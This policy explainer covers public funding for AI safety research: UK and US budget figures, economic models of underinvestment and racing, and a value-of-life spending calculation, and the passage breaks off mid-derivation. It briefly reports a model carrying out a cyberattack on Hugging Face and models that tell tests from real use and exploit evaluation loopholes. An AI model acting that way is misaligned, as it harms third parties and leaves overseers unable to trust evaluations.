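# How governments should time and size public funding for AI safety research

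## What AI safety research is and what governments now spend on it

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Governments have only recently given it its own budget line, and the United States opened its first office for this work in 2023. Governments spend far more on making AI more capable, on the computers it runs on, and on bringing it into laboratories, hospitals and armed forces. An official who plans the safety budget has to start from current spending and judge whether the work needs public money at all, how much it needs, how to divide research money between safety and capability, and when to spend it.

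Political interest in AI safety rose sharply during 2026. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning tools. The next day, a member of Congress cited the attack in a hearing on the US testing centre's budget, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In October the British government announced more money for its own institute. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

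### Safety research, capability research and compute

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing and security. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology defines alignment as the effort to steer advanced AI systems so that they reliably act as people intend, without unintentional or harmful behaviour (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The Alignment Project, a British-led fund, supports research on alignment.

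Capability research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. A robotics company that trains a model to control more kinds of factory machine is doing capability research. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which invests public money in British AI companies, is expanding into this field. Budgets often mix capability research with spending on the use of AI, such as a hospital's purchase of software to read X-rays. Such a purchase is regularly counted in totals for "AI investment", although it pays for no AI research.

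Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, run and study AI systems. One public example is the US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computing and datasets. Compute is hard to divide by purpose, because the same cluster can train a stronger model one week and test it for dangerous behaviour the next.

Some projects fit none of these definitions well. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. The lab may well prevent serious harm, including harm from people who use AI to help make a pathogen. But its research will make AI better at detecting disease without making the AI systems that an attacker might use any less dangerous. The lab is one of the largest safety projects in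 the country if safety research covers any defence against what AI makes possible, but it doesn't count if safety research has to change the AI system itself. Britain's AI minister takes the broader view and presents the lab as part of British leadership in "AI safety and security".

### Hazard, discounting and spillover

In economic models of safety spending, safety research has value because it lowers the hazard in later years. The hazard is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is a constant h per year, the chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is (1 − h)^T. For example, a hazard of 1% a year gives about a 9.6% chance of a catastrophe within ten years.

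Discounting means counting a future cost or benefit for less than the same amount today. At a discount rate r, a sum X in t years counts as X / (1 + r)^t. At 3% a year, £100 million ten years away counts as about £74 million now. The rate matters a good deal for research because the costs come early and the benefits late.

A spillover is a benefit or harm that research brings to people who did not fund it. If a British institute publishes a better way to test models for dangerous skills, developers and regulators in other countries can use it for free. Capability research has spillovers too, and some are harmful, as when a published technique helps an attacker.

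### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute tests the most powerful AI models before their release and does its own research. An opinion article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, gives two figures for the institute's funding: £240 million from the British government in 2025, and an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million would cover a little over three and a half years at that rate, so it is probably a multi-year settlement that includes the annual budget, and adding the two figures would count some of the money twice.

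The Budget of 28 October 2026 added £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury did not say how many years this money covers, although in the same announcement it gave another body, the AI Economics Institute, £23 million over three years. The institute's annual budget is therefore very uncertain. It would rise from £66 million to about £106 million if the institute spent the new money over three years, or to £186 million if it spent it all in one year.

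The Alignment Project, which the institute leads, is smaller and more international. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology put the fund at over £27 million. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026, and would average about £450,000 each if they used the whole fund. A second round was due to open in the summer of 2026. Researchers can also receive mentoring from the institute's scientists and access to compute.

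The £27 million includes both public and private money, so counting all of it as government funding would overstate public spending. The project's supporters include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the AI company Anthropic and several philanthropic funds, as well as public bodies such as UK Research and Innovation. The department gave an amount only for OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, so the public share could be anything up to about £21 million. Any money the institute itself contributes may already be counted in its £66 million.

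Ministers use a much wider category than those above, "AI security". *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary of the October Budget by the trade association techUK, puts its funding at more than £415 million. The institute's £120 million is less than a third of that total. The rest is £165 million for biosecurity, including the new lab, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that will use AI to improve cyber defences, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

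### The United States

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Some accounts put its budget for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, at $10 million and others at $15 million, and both figures are correct. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and FedScoop notes that the centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget* also gives $10 million, out of $1.847 billion for NIST.

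The other $5 million is half of a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the loan gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 together. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, gives a third figure for 2026 of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, including CAISI's $10 million.

The two-year loan has ended, so $15 million is a poor baseline for 2027. Congress had not passed any regular spending bills when the new fiscal year began on 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) describes a stopgap law that keeps military construction running until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. If the same terms apply to the Commerce Department, CAISI's funding is back to about $10 million a year.

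Proposals for CAISI's 2027 funding range widely. A president's budget request is only a proposal, and an authorisation by Congress permits a level of funding without supplying it. An agency can spend only after Congress passes an appropriation. The president requested $27 million for CAISI in 2027, with a base of $11 million and $16 million for expansion. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says he did so because a procedural rule barred bills from exceeding a ceiling set by House appropriators, which was then $20 million. Obernolte said that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needs. IFP estimates that the full list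 of tasks would cost $84 million a year.

In November, the $100 million figure returned in a House bill that would give CAISI that amount each year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The bill's Republican backers hope to pass it before 3 January 2027, when a Democratic majority takes over the House. Their chances look uncertain, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Obernolte's Democratic partner on a broader AI bill was rewriting that bill and might proceed without him.

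The closest Senate figure is much less specific. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the spending bill, gives $1.1 billion for NIST and has no separate line for CAISI. The $1.1 billion can't be counted as safety funding, since NIST works on everything from quantum science to manufacturing.

### Other governments

Outside Britain and the United States, public money for AI safety research is often part of joint programmes or wider science budgets. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Australia's AI Safety Institute both support the Alignment Project, but the British department published no amount for either.

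Totals for AI as a whole are easier to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, counts about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024 across the European countries it tracks. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion of this, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. Germany committed $206.6 million in 2024 alone, 40% of its total for the period. For compute, the report counts supercomputers rather than spending. Europe and Central Asia had 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, and much of the growth came from a joint European programme. None of these figures separates out safety research.

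### Public money for capability and use, and private money

The Genesis Mission is the main American programme for AI in science. A presidential order created it in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department has offered $293 million to teams that apply AI to more than 20 problems in areas such as biotechnology and nuclear energy (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The smaller awards range from $500,000 to $750,000, and the larger ones from $6 million to $15 million over three years. A single $15 million award would equal CAISI's entire funding for 2026.

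In July 2026 the White House pledged a broader $5 billion for AI in science. It is unclear how much of this is new money. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the government will draw it from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies while total federal research funding falls. The pledge exceeds the $4.0 billion the president requested for the NSF in 2027, although the Senate committee's bill would keep that agency at $8.8 billion. The pledge also helps define the budget of the Genesis Mission, so it may overlap with the Energy Department's $293 million.

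Defence requests are roughly ten times larger. The administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It wanted Congress to approve the money through reconciliation, a fast-track procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called that strategy "risky and uncoordinated".

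Among the smaller sums, MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reports $30 million in 2026 for the National AI Research Resource. Mondaq's *NIST Expands Federal AI Capacity; Florida Proposes AI Bill Of Rights* describes a single $20 million NIST investment that covers both the use of AI and security. It funds two further centres, one to raise manufacturing productivity with AI and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack.

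The US federal government committed about $5.9 billion to AI in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's count of actual awards, which gives the best overall view of American public spending on AI. Grants made up $5.05 billion of this, with the NSF and the health department each supplying roughly 40% of the grant money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, a figure that excludes what technology companies spend on their own data centres.

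### The figures side by side

| Item | Amount | Year or period | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, settlement | £240m | Given in 2025, probably for several years | Whole institute | Mint |
| UK AI Security Institute, annual budget | About £66m | Per year | Whole institute; probably part of the £240m | Mint |
| UK AI Security Institute, addition | £120m | October 2026 Budget, no years given | Testing, research, technical standards | HM Treasury |
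| Alignment Project | Over £27m | February 2026 | Public, company and philanthropic money; £5.6m from OpenAI | Department for Science, Innovation & Technology |
| UK "AI security" package | Over £415m | October 2026 Budget | The institute's £120m, biosecurity, cyber defence | techUK |
| UK Sovereign AI | £140m | October 2026 Budget | Investment in companies, purchases of research | techUK |
| CAISI, appropriation | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | The centre alone | Roll Call |
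| CAISI, with loan | About $15m | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | IFP |
| NIST AI research | $55m | Fiscal 2026 | CAISI and NIST's other AI work | MeriTalk |
| CAISI, president's request | $27m | Fiscal 2027 | Proposal | IFP |
| CAISI, House committee bill | $20m a year | Fiscal 2027–2032 | Authorisation, not yet law | Roll Call |
| CAISI, later House bill | $100m a year | 2027–2029 | Proposal | Vedomosti |
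| NIST, Senate committee bill | $1.1bn | Fiscal 2027 | All of NIST, no CAISI line | Senate Appropriations Committee |
| Genesis Mission, Energy Department | $293m | Announced March 2026 | Use of AI in science and technology | Liu |
| AI-for-science pledge | $5bn | July 2026, no years given | Money from existing agencies | Kovac |
| National AI Research Resource | $30m | Fiscal 2026 | Shared compute and data | MacKenzie |
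| US defence AI infrastructure | $46bn | Fiscal 2027 | Request | MeriTalk |
| US public AI awards | About $5.9bn | 2024 | Grants, contracts and similar agreements, all purposes | Stanford HAI |
| UK public AI contracts | $454m | 2024 | Contracts only, often at their maximum value | Stanford HAI |
| German public AI contracts | $207m | 2024 | Contracts only, often at their maximum value | Stanford HAI |
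| US private AI investment | $285.9bn | 2025 | Private money, all purposes | Stanford HAI |

Britain and the United States together spend roughly $100 million a year on AI safety by the narrowest count, which includes only their two national institutes. This assumes an exchange rate of about $1.35 to the pound and leaves out the October addition, because nobody can yet say how it will be split across years.

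### Why the ratio of safety to capability spending moves so much

These figures support almost any ratio that a speaker would like to quote. The next table divides some of them by one another.

| Counted as safety | Counted as capability or use | Safety : capability |
|---|---|---|
| UK: whole "AI security" package, £415m | Rest of the October package, about £285m | 1.5 : 1 |
| UK: the institute's addition, £120m | Sovereign AI, £140m | 1 : 1.2 |
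| UK: the institute's addition, £120m | Rest of the October package, about £580m | 1 : 5 |
| US: NIST AI research, $55m | Energy Department's Genesis money, $293m | 1 : 5 |
| US: CAISI with loan, $15m | Energy Department's Genesis money, $293m | 1 : 20 |
| US: CAISI appropriation, $10m | AI-for-science pledge, $5bn | 1 : 500 |
| US: CAISI appropriation, $10m | All public AI awards of 2024, $5.9bn | 1 : 590 |
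| US: CAISI appropriation, $10m | Private AI investment of 2025, $285.9bn | 1 : 29,000 |

Safety's share of Britain's October package depends on what counts as safety. It is more than half under the government's label, but about a sixth if only the institute is included. The difference is £295 million for biosecurity and cyber defence, which raises the same classification problem as the AI Biosecurity Lab.

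The American ratios vary instead because the safety side counts so little spending, only that of one or two offices with AI safety or standards in their remit. A university group with an NSF grant to study how to make models reliable is doing safety research by any definition, but its grant is counted among the $5.9 billion of general AI awards. The true safety figure is therefore higher than $10 million, but the published categories don't show by how much. The capability figure is also too high, because much of the health department's grant money probably pays for medical studies that use AI without advancing it. Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, which further blurs the line between the two categories.

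Comparisons between countries also have problems. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while Mint compares £66 million with $10 million, a ratio of about nine. The loan accounts for the whole difference. Stanford HAI warns against comparing its American and European totals. The American data include grants, which make up most of the money, and record actual commitments. The European data exclude grants and, for long-running framework agreements, usually record the most a government could spend. Stanford HAI's headline comparison also needs care, because it sets twelve years of American public spending, $20.4 billion, against a single year of private investment.

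In-kind contributions can also inflate a funding total. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the British biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the lab's public funding. These credits cost the companies less than their face value if the companies have spare computing capacity, and the lab may not use all of them.

A finance ministry can still build a usable baseline by using a single year, counting only money that a legislature has approved, and listing ambiguous projects separately. The October package has no breakdown by year, but applying only the last step divides it into £120 million for safety research and testing, £295 million for defence against biological and cyber threats, and about £285 million for capability, skills and use. The last group also includes some safety work, because part of Sovereign AI's procurement money will go to AI security and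 assurance.

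## Checking that public money is needed

A government has good reason to pay for safety research only if companies would otherwise do too little of it. AI companies already do some. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though most such efforts are voluntary. A budget official therefore needs to know which kinds of safety work companies leave undone.

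### Why companies may do too little

Much of the harm from an AI accident can fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. A developer loses customers if its model gives them bad advice, but it may lose very little if a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital. Courts can order the developer to pay, but they can't collect more than it owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when its possible liabilities exceed its assets. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets could cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1% to 0.5% by spending $1 billion on research. The research would save society $5 billion on average but the company only $250 million, so the company has no financial reason to fund it.

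This problem mostly affects work on rare, very large accidents and on misuse against third parties. Companies have far more reason to prevent the small, frequent errors that annoy their own customers. Trout (2025) makes a similar distinction in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, arguing that market forces already reinforce liability where a product harms its buyers or the risk is small.

Rivals can also copy the results of safety research that another company paid for up front. Copying matters most for general methods, such as ways to interpret a model or test it for dangerous skills. It matters much less for training data that suits only one company's model, or for the security of a company's own servers, which also protects its trade secrets. The copying argument for public funding is weaker for safety research than for ordinary research, because a company gains when its rivals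 become safer. Trout points out that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. That gives a company some reason to share its safety methods, but it would still rather have someone else pay to develop them.

Finally, a company in a race can fall behind if it delays. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, a company can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, and its rivals then have reason to do the same. The race mainly discourages work that causes delay, such as long tests before a release or a pause to investigate a strange result. Companies can still do work that runs alongside development or makes a product more reliable. Public money does little to solve the problem of delay, since a grant can pay for testers but can't make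 up the weeks a company loses to a rival. Even a company without rivals has reason to hurry because it would prefer its profits sooner, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts this discounting as a separate part of the incentive.

### Who pays for ordinary safety work

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost and the provider doesn't. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model.

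The provider first decides how many examples to collect for safety training, and then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm decides how many examples of its own to add, and the firms then compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents before any additional safety training. The firm collects k examples and the provider collects n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples fit each firm's work less well. β measures how quickly accidents fall as training data grows.

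Each firm tops up the provider's work until total safety training reaches a target T:

T = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here A measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of one example. The firm adds T − n^ρ, or nothing if the provider has already reached the target.

The market can invest too little because the provider pays for all of its own safety work but receives only part of the benefit through fees. Under subscription fees, and as long as firms still top up, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount that is best for the industry, where φ is the provider's bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the provider collects only a quarter of that amount. The firms would jointly gain by paying for more, but each bargains alone.

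Competition among the firms has the opposite effect. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. With enough similar firms, they also spend more than would maximise the combined total of profits and customers' market gains. By Tsoy's condition, this takes at least eight firms if their products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). But that total leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so the result doesn't show that society has too much safety. Tougher competition can also reduce safety work because it leaves firms with less profit to spend.

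A subsidy's effect depends on who receives it. Suppose the target T is 100, ρ is 0.5, and the provider has collected 1,296 examples. These are worth 36 to each firm, so each firm adds 64 of its own. If a ministry pays the provider to collect 4,096 examples, they are worth 64 to each firm, which then cuts its own contribution to 36. The total is still 100, so the ministry has saved the firms money without making any model safer. If the ministry instead pays half the price of the firms' own examples, and β is 1, the target rises to about 141.

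| Measure | Effect on total safety training | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for firms | Rises if the standard exceeds the firms' target | Firms, which may stop using the model |
| Audit of the provider's model | Rises only if the required level exceeds the firms' target | Provider, which may leave the market |
| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Provider and firms, through lower profits |
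| Subsidy to firms | Rises if firms still do their own training | Government |
| Subsidy to provider | Rises only if firms do none of their own | Government, perhaps with a tax on the industry |

Audits and fines need little public money beyond administration, but they lower profits, which may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety and profits. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which favours audits, and leaves out catastrophic risk. The model therefore covers the kind of error companies have most reason to fix, and a ministry can't use it to dismiss the case for research on larger dangers.

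### What changes in a race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

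When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. A company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level, but companies race even above that level, where the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

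Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many companies are competing. Below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers spend part of them on safety, while above it the same money increases the risk. This is a strong argument against general grants to developers in a crowded race, even if the grant agreement mentions safety. The terms of a subsidy to one company should also reflect how it changes rivals' choices. The model does not rule out other public spending, including a cautious public AI project that could encourage private developers to slow down.

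*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies would slow down without government intervention. In its model, each company can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The hazard of a disaster is zero until the leading company's capability passes the level that current safety can handle, and it doesn't fall as capability moves further past that level. A disaster ends both companies' profits. Before that, a company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

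If both companies slow to the speed of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A company that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with an "effective hazard", a single rate that summarises the danger of racing:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race and can't sustain a joint slowdown.
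- If it lies between the two amounts, both racing and slowing down are stable, because neither company gains by changing course alone.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, slowing down is stable and unlimited racing isn't.

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A constant hazard of 0.9 once capability is ahead of safety lies between them, so the companies could settle into either pattern. If research raises g to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and unlimited racing is no longer stable. Public safety research could therefore help end a race as well as reduce the danger directly. But if the hazard instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

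The value of safety research also depends on whether AI is still dangerous after development stops. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an AI model that is ahead of safety remains dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. In the earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assumed that only development creates risk, so stopping development is enough to end it. A pause needs much more safety research alongside it if the danger continues.

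In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, neither company can pay to speed up safety research, so the model can't show that companies underfund it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, likewise fixes the speed of safety learning and only sketches a version in which the players choose how much to spend. The race models give good reasons to want more safety research, but weaker evidence on who should pay for it.

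Companies may neglect to fund outside evaluators who track their internal models. When companies keep new models secret, one of them can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range of hazard, long delays in disclosure can make a joint slowdown impossible. Public money for these evaluators could therefore reduce risk even if they discover no new safety technique.

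### Public money that replaces private money

The most practical objection to a subsidy is that the company would have done the work anyway. If companies cut their own spending by a share d of what the government adds, each extra pound of research costs the government 1 / (1 − d) pounds. With d at 60%, a £10 million grant produces £4 million of extra research, so each extra pound costs £2.50, rising to £10 with d at 90%.

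Public funding probably displaces a lot of company spending when the work protects revenue, such as reducing errors in a customer-service product. Displacement also depends on timing, since a grant may pay for a technique that companies would have released a few months later. It can rise after an incident, because a company that has just had an embarrassing failure has more reason to pay for repairs itself. An official should therefore compare a proposal with what companies are likely to do over the whole grant period, and treat last year's spending as only a rough guide.

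Public funding should displace little company spending (d should be low) where companies have little to gain from the research. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project shows that a company will pay for some shared research, but that doesn't mean companies will cover the rest. A company may move displaced money into other safety work, but in a race it may well spend the money on developing AI faster.

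### Safety work that removes early warnings

A less familiar objection is that public funding could reduce total safety spending in later years, even if no company cuts its budget immediately. Companies and governments often increase their safety budgets after a visible failure. If public research prevents small failures but leaves the underlying problem in place, it may also prevent the alarm that would have led to a larger effort. The attack on Hugging Face drew a quick reaction in Congress, but that doesn't show that lasting funding follows or that governments spend it well.

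The objection applies most strongly to superficial fixes. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Training that removes bad behaviour only during tests would leave the danger in place and make it harder to detect.

The chance that a small failure will serve as a warning is a poor reason to let preventable accidents happen. Small failures harm people, and a disaster may come without one first. The objection that safety research hides warnings also has little force against research that doesn't hide failures, such as work on the basic causes of misalignment or on ways to verify an international agreement. Testing can produce warnings without an accident if the testers publish what they find. A government can meet much of the objection by requiring researchers it funds to report failures before they repair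 them.

### Making companies pay instead

Liability, insurance and regulation could make companies pay for safety themselves. Liability deals most directly with harm to outsiders and may also slow a race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies lose only their own future profits in a disaster, and note that they would slow down more readily if they also bore losses to society.

In an extension of his model, Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from firms to the provider changes only the access fee, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability makes safety training more valuable, but it also makes the whole market less profitable. If training can't prevent most of the accidents in question, the lost profit can outweigh the stronger incentive, and investment in safety falls. Liability also remains a weak incentive to prevent losses larger than a company's assets.

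Insurance can increase spending on safety. An insurer has reason to inspect AI developers, charge careless ones more, and even fund safety research that would reduce claims. Insurance also creates moral hazard, because an insured company has less to lose from an accident. Trout reports that insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance.

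Trout concludes that insurance could improve safety at the leading AI companies, but that a suitable market is unlikely to arise unless governments require cover. His proposed mandate would apply to catastrophic risks, ban "pure captives" (insurers owned by the company they cover), and encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Such a mutual might also reduce the copying problem, since it would benefit when one member's safety method prevented losses at another. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, although he says it didn't finance the research. Even with a good policy, losses above its limit would still fall on outsiders.

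Regulation works well when a precaution already exists and the government has authority over the developer. But a rule can't guarantee that someone will invent a missing precaution, and an auditor can't enforce a level of safety that nobody knows how to measure. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which leaves out the cost of making enforcement possible. Good regulation therefore often requires public research on tests and shared methods. If developers could adopt a precaution today, the government should usually try to make them pay for it before offering a subsidy.

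### A short test for a proposed project

An official can ask five questions before discussing the size of a grant:

1. Who would suffer the harm that the project aims to prevent? If it is mainly the company and its customers, the company should normally pay.
2. What would companies do without the grant? Applicants should show existing plans and budgets, so that the official can make a rough estimate of d.
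3. Could a rule, liability or compulsory insurance secure the same work? If so, the official should explain why a subsidy is better.
4. Will other developers and regulators be able to use the results? A company that keeps them secret can't justify the grant by their benefit to others.
5. Will the project reveal failures or merely make them less visible? The grant should require disclosure, with a delay where immediate publication would help attackers.

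A company that wants money to stop its chatbot from giving wrong refund advice would fail at the first question. A university team seeking money to develop a public test for models that behave differently when evaluated would probably pass all five, unless a company already planned to release an equivalent test. The answer is less clear for a developer that wants money to extend its own safety checks before a release. The checks may protect outsiders, but the delay would probably hurt the developer more than the expense, and a rule that also applies to all its rivals would address that better than a grant.

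## Setting the total

Published figures for a government's safety research budget range from $26 million a year, for a minimal version of one American office, to 29.5% of US GDP, or about $8.5 trillion a year. They come from four methods: weighing costs against benefits, finding what a given sum must achieve to break even, adding up the cost of a list of tasks, and reserving a fixed share of a larger budget.

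### Weighing costs against benefits

American agencies value small reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This figure is called the "value of a statistical life", and it isn't the price of any particular person's life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same value to the chance that AI kills everyone. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual American GDP per person (about $85,000).

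That is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. To find the best level of spending, Jones needs to know how much risk the money removes. In his model a person has income y, spends x on lowering the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of several years, and kills everyone with probability δ(x). People who survive have a future worth V, which they discount by a factor β. The person chooses x to maximise

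u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption. At the best x, the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in safety:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

Jones then multiplies both sides by x and divides them by u′(c) · c. He writes η for the elasticity of risk, the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. This gives

x / c = η × δ(x) × [β · V / (u′(c) · c)]

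Spending relative to consumption therefore equals the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption.

For a first estimate, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% and that increasing spending by 1% reduces it by at least 0.01% of its initial level. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption per person, which was about $56,000 in 2023. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be best.

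In dollars, the same calculation gives 0.01 × 1% × $10 million = $1,000 a person. That sum has to cover the whole period before the danger arrives, so over ten years it is $100 a year, or about 0.18% of consumption. For 340 million Americans, that is $34 billion a year, still hundreds of times what Britain and the United States now spend on their two national institutes.

#### The full model and a problem with its units

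Jones's fuller version replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve. If people spend a share s of GDP each year for T years, the risk that remains is

δ = δ0 × [(1 − φ) + φ · (1 − ξ)^(s·T)]

Here δ0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. The baseline sets δ0 at 1%, φ and ξ at 0.5, and T at ten years, and gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

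This result conflicts with the value of life used to calculate it. Spending 15.8% of GDP costs about $13,400 a person each year, or $134,000 over the decade. Removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000, and the baseline removes a third of it, worth about $33,000. The conflict arises because the March 2025 draft measures the value of life in single years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as if it were one year's. Measured in ten-year periods, the value of life is 18, not 180.

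The last column of the table repeats Jones's calculation with the units matched. The other columns are his.

| Case (baseline except as stated) | Jones's best share of GDP | Risk left at that share | Best share, units matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0 |
| Starting risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 0 |
| Starting risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 0 |
| Only 20% of risk removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0 |
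| 80% of risk removable | 20.8% | 0.39% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | 0 (just) |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 0 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 0 |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 0 |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 0 |
| One future generation counted | 29.5% | 0.56% | About 4.9% |

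After the correction, Jones's percentages apply to larger risks. With the units matched, the best share is 15.8% when the starting risk is 10%, and 8.3% when it is 5%. When the starting risk is below about 2.4%, the best share is zero if everything else stays at the baseline. Jones chose 1% as a cautious figure for the risk. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A reader who accepts those estimates can still use this model to defend very large sums, but someone who believes the risk is 1% can't, unless they also place some weight on future people or expect money to work better than Jones assumes.

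#### When the best amount is zero

Jones also derives the condition under which the best spending is nothing at all. Let W be what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline W is about 0.6. By Jones's approximation, spending should be zero if

ξ × T × W < 1

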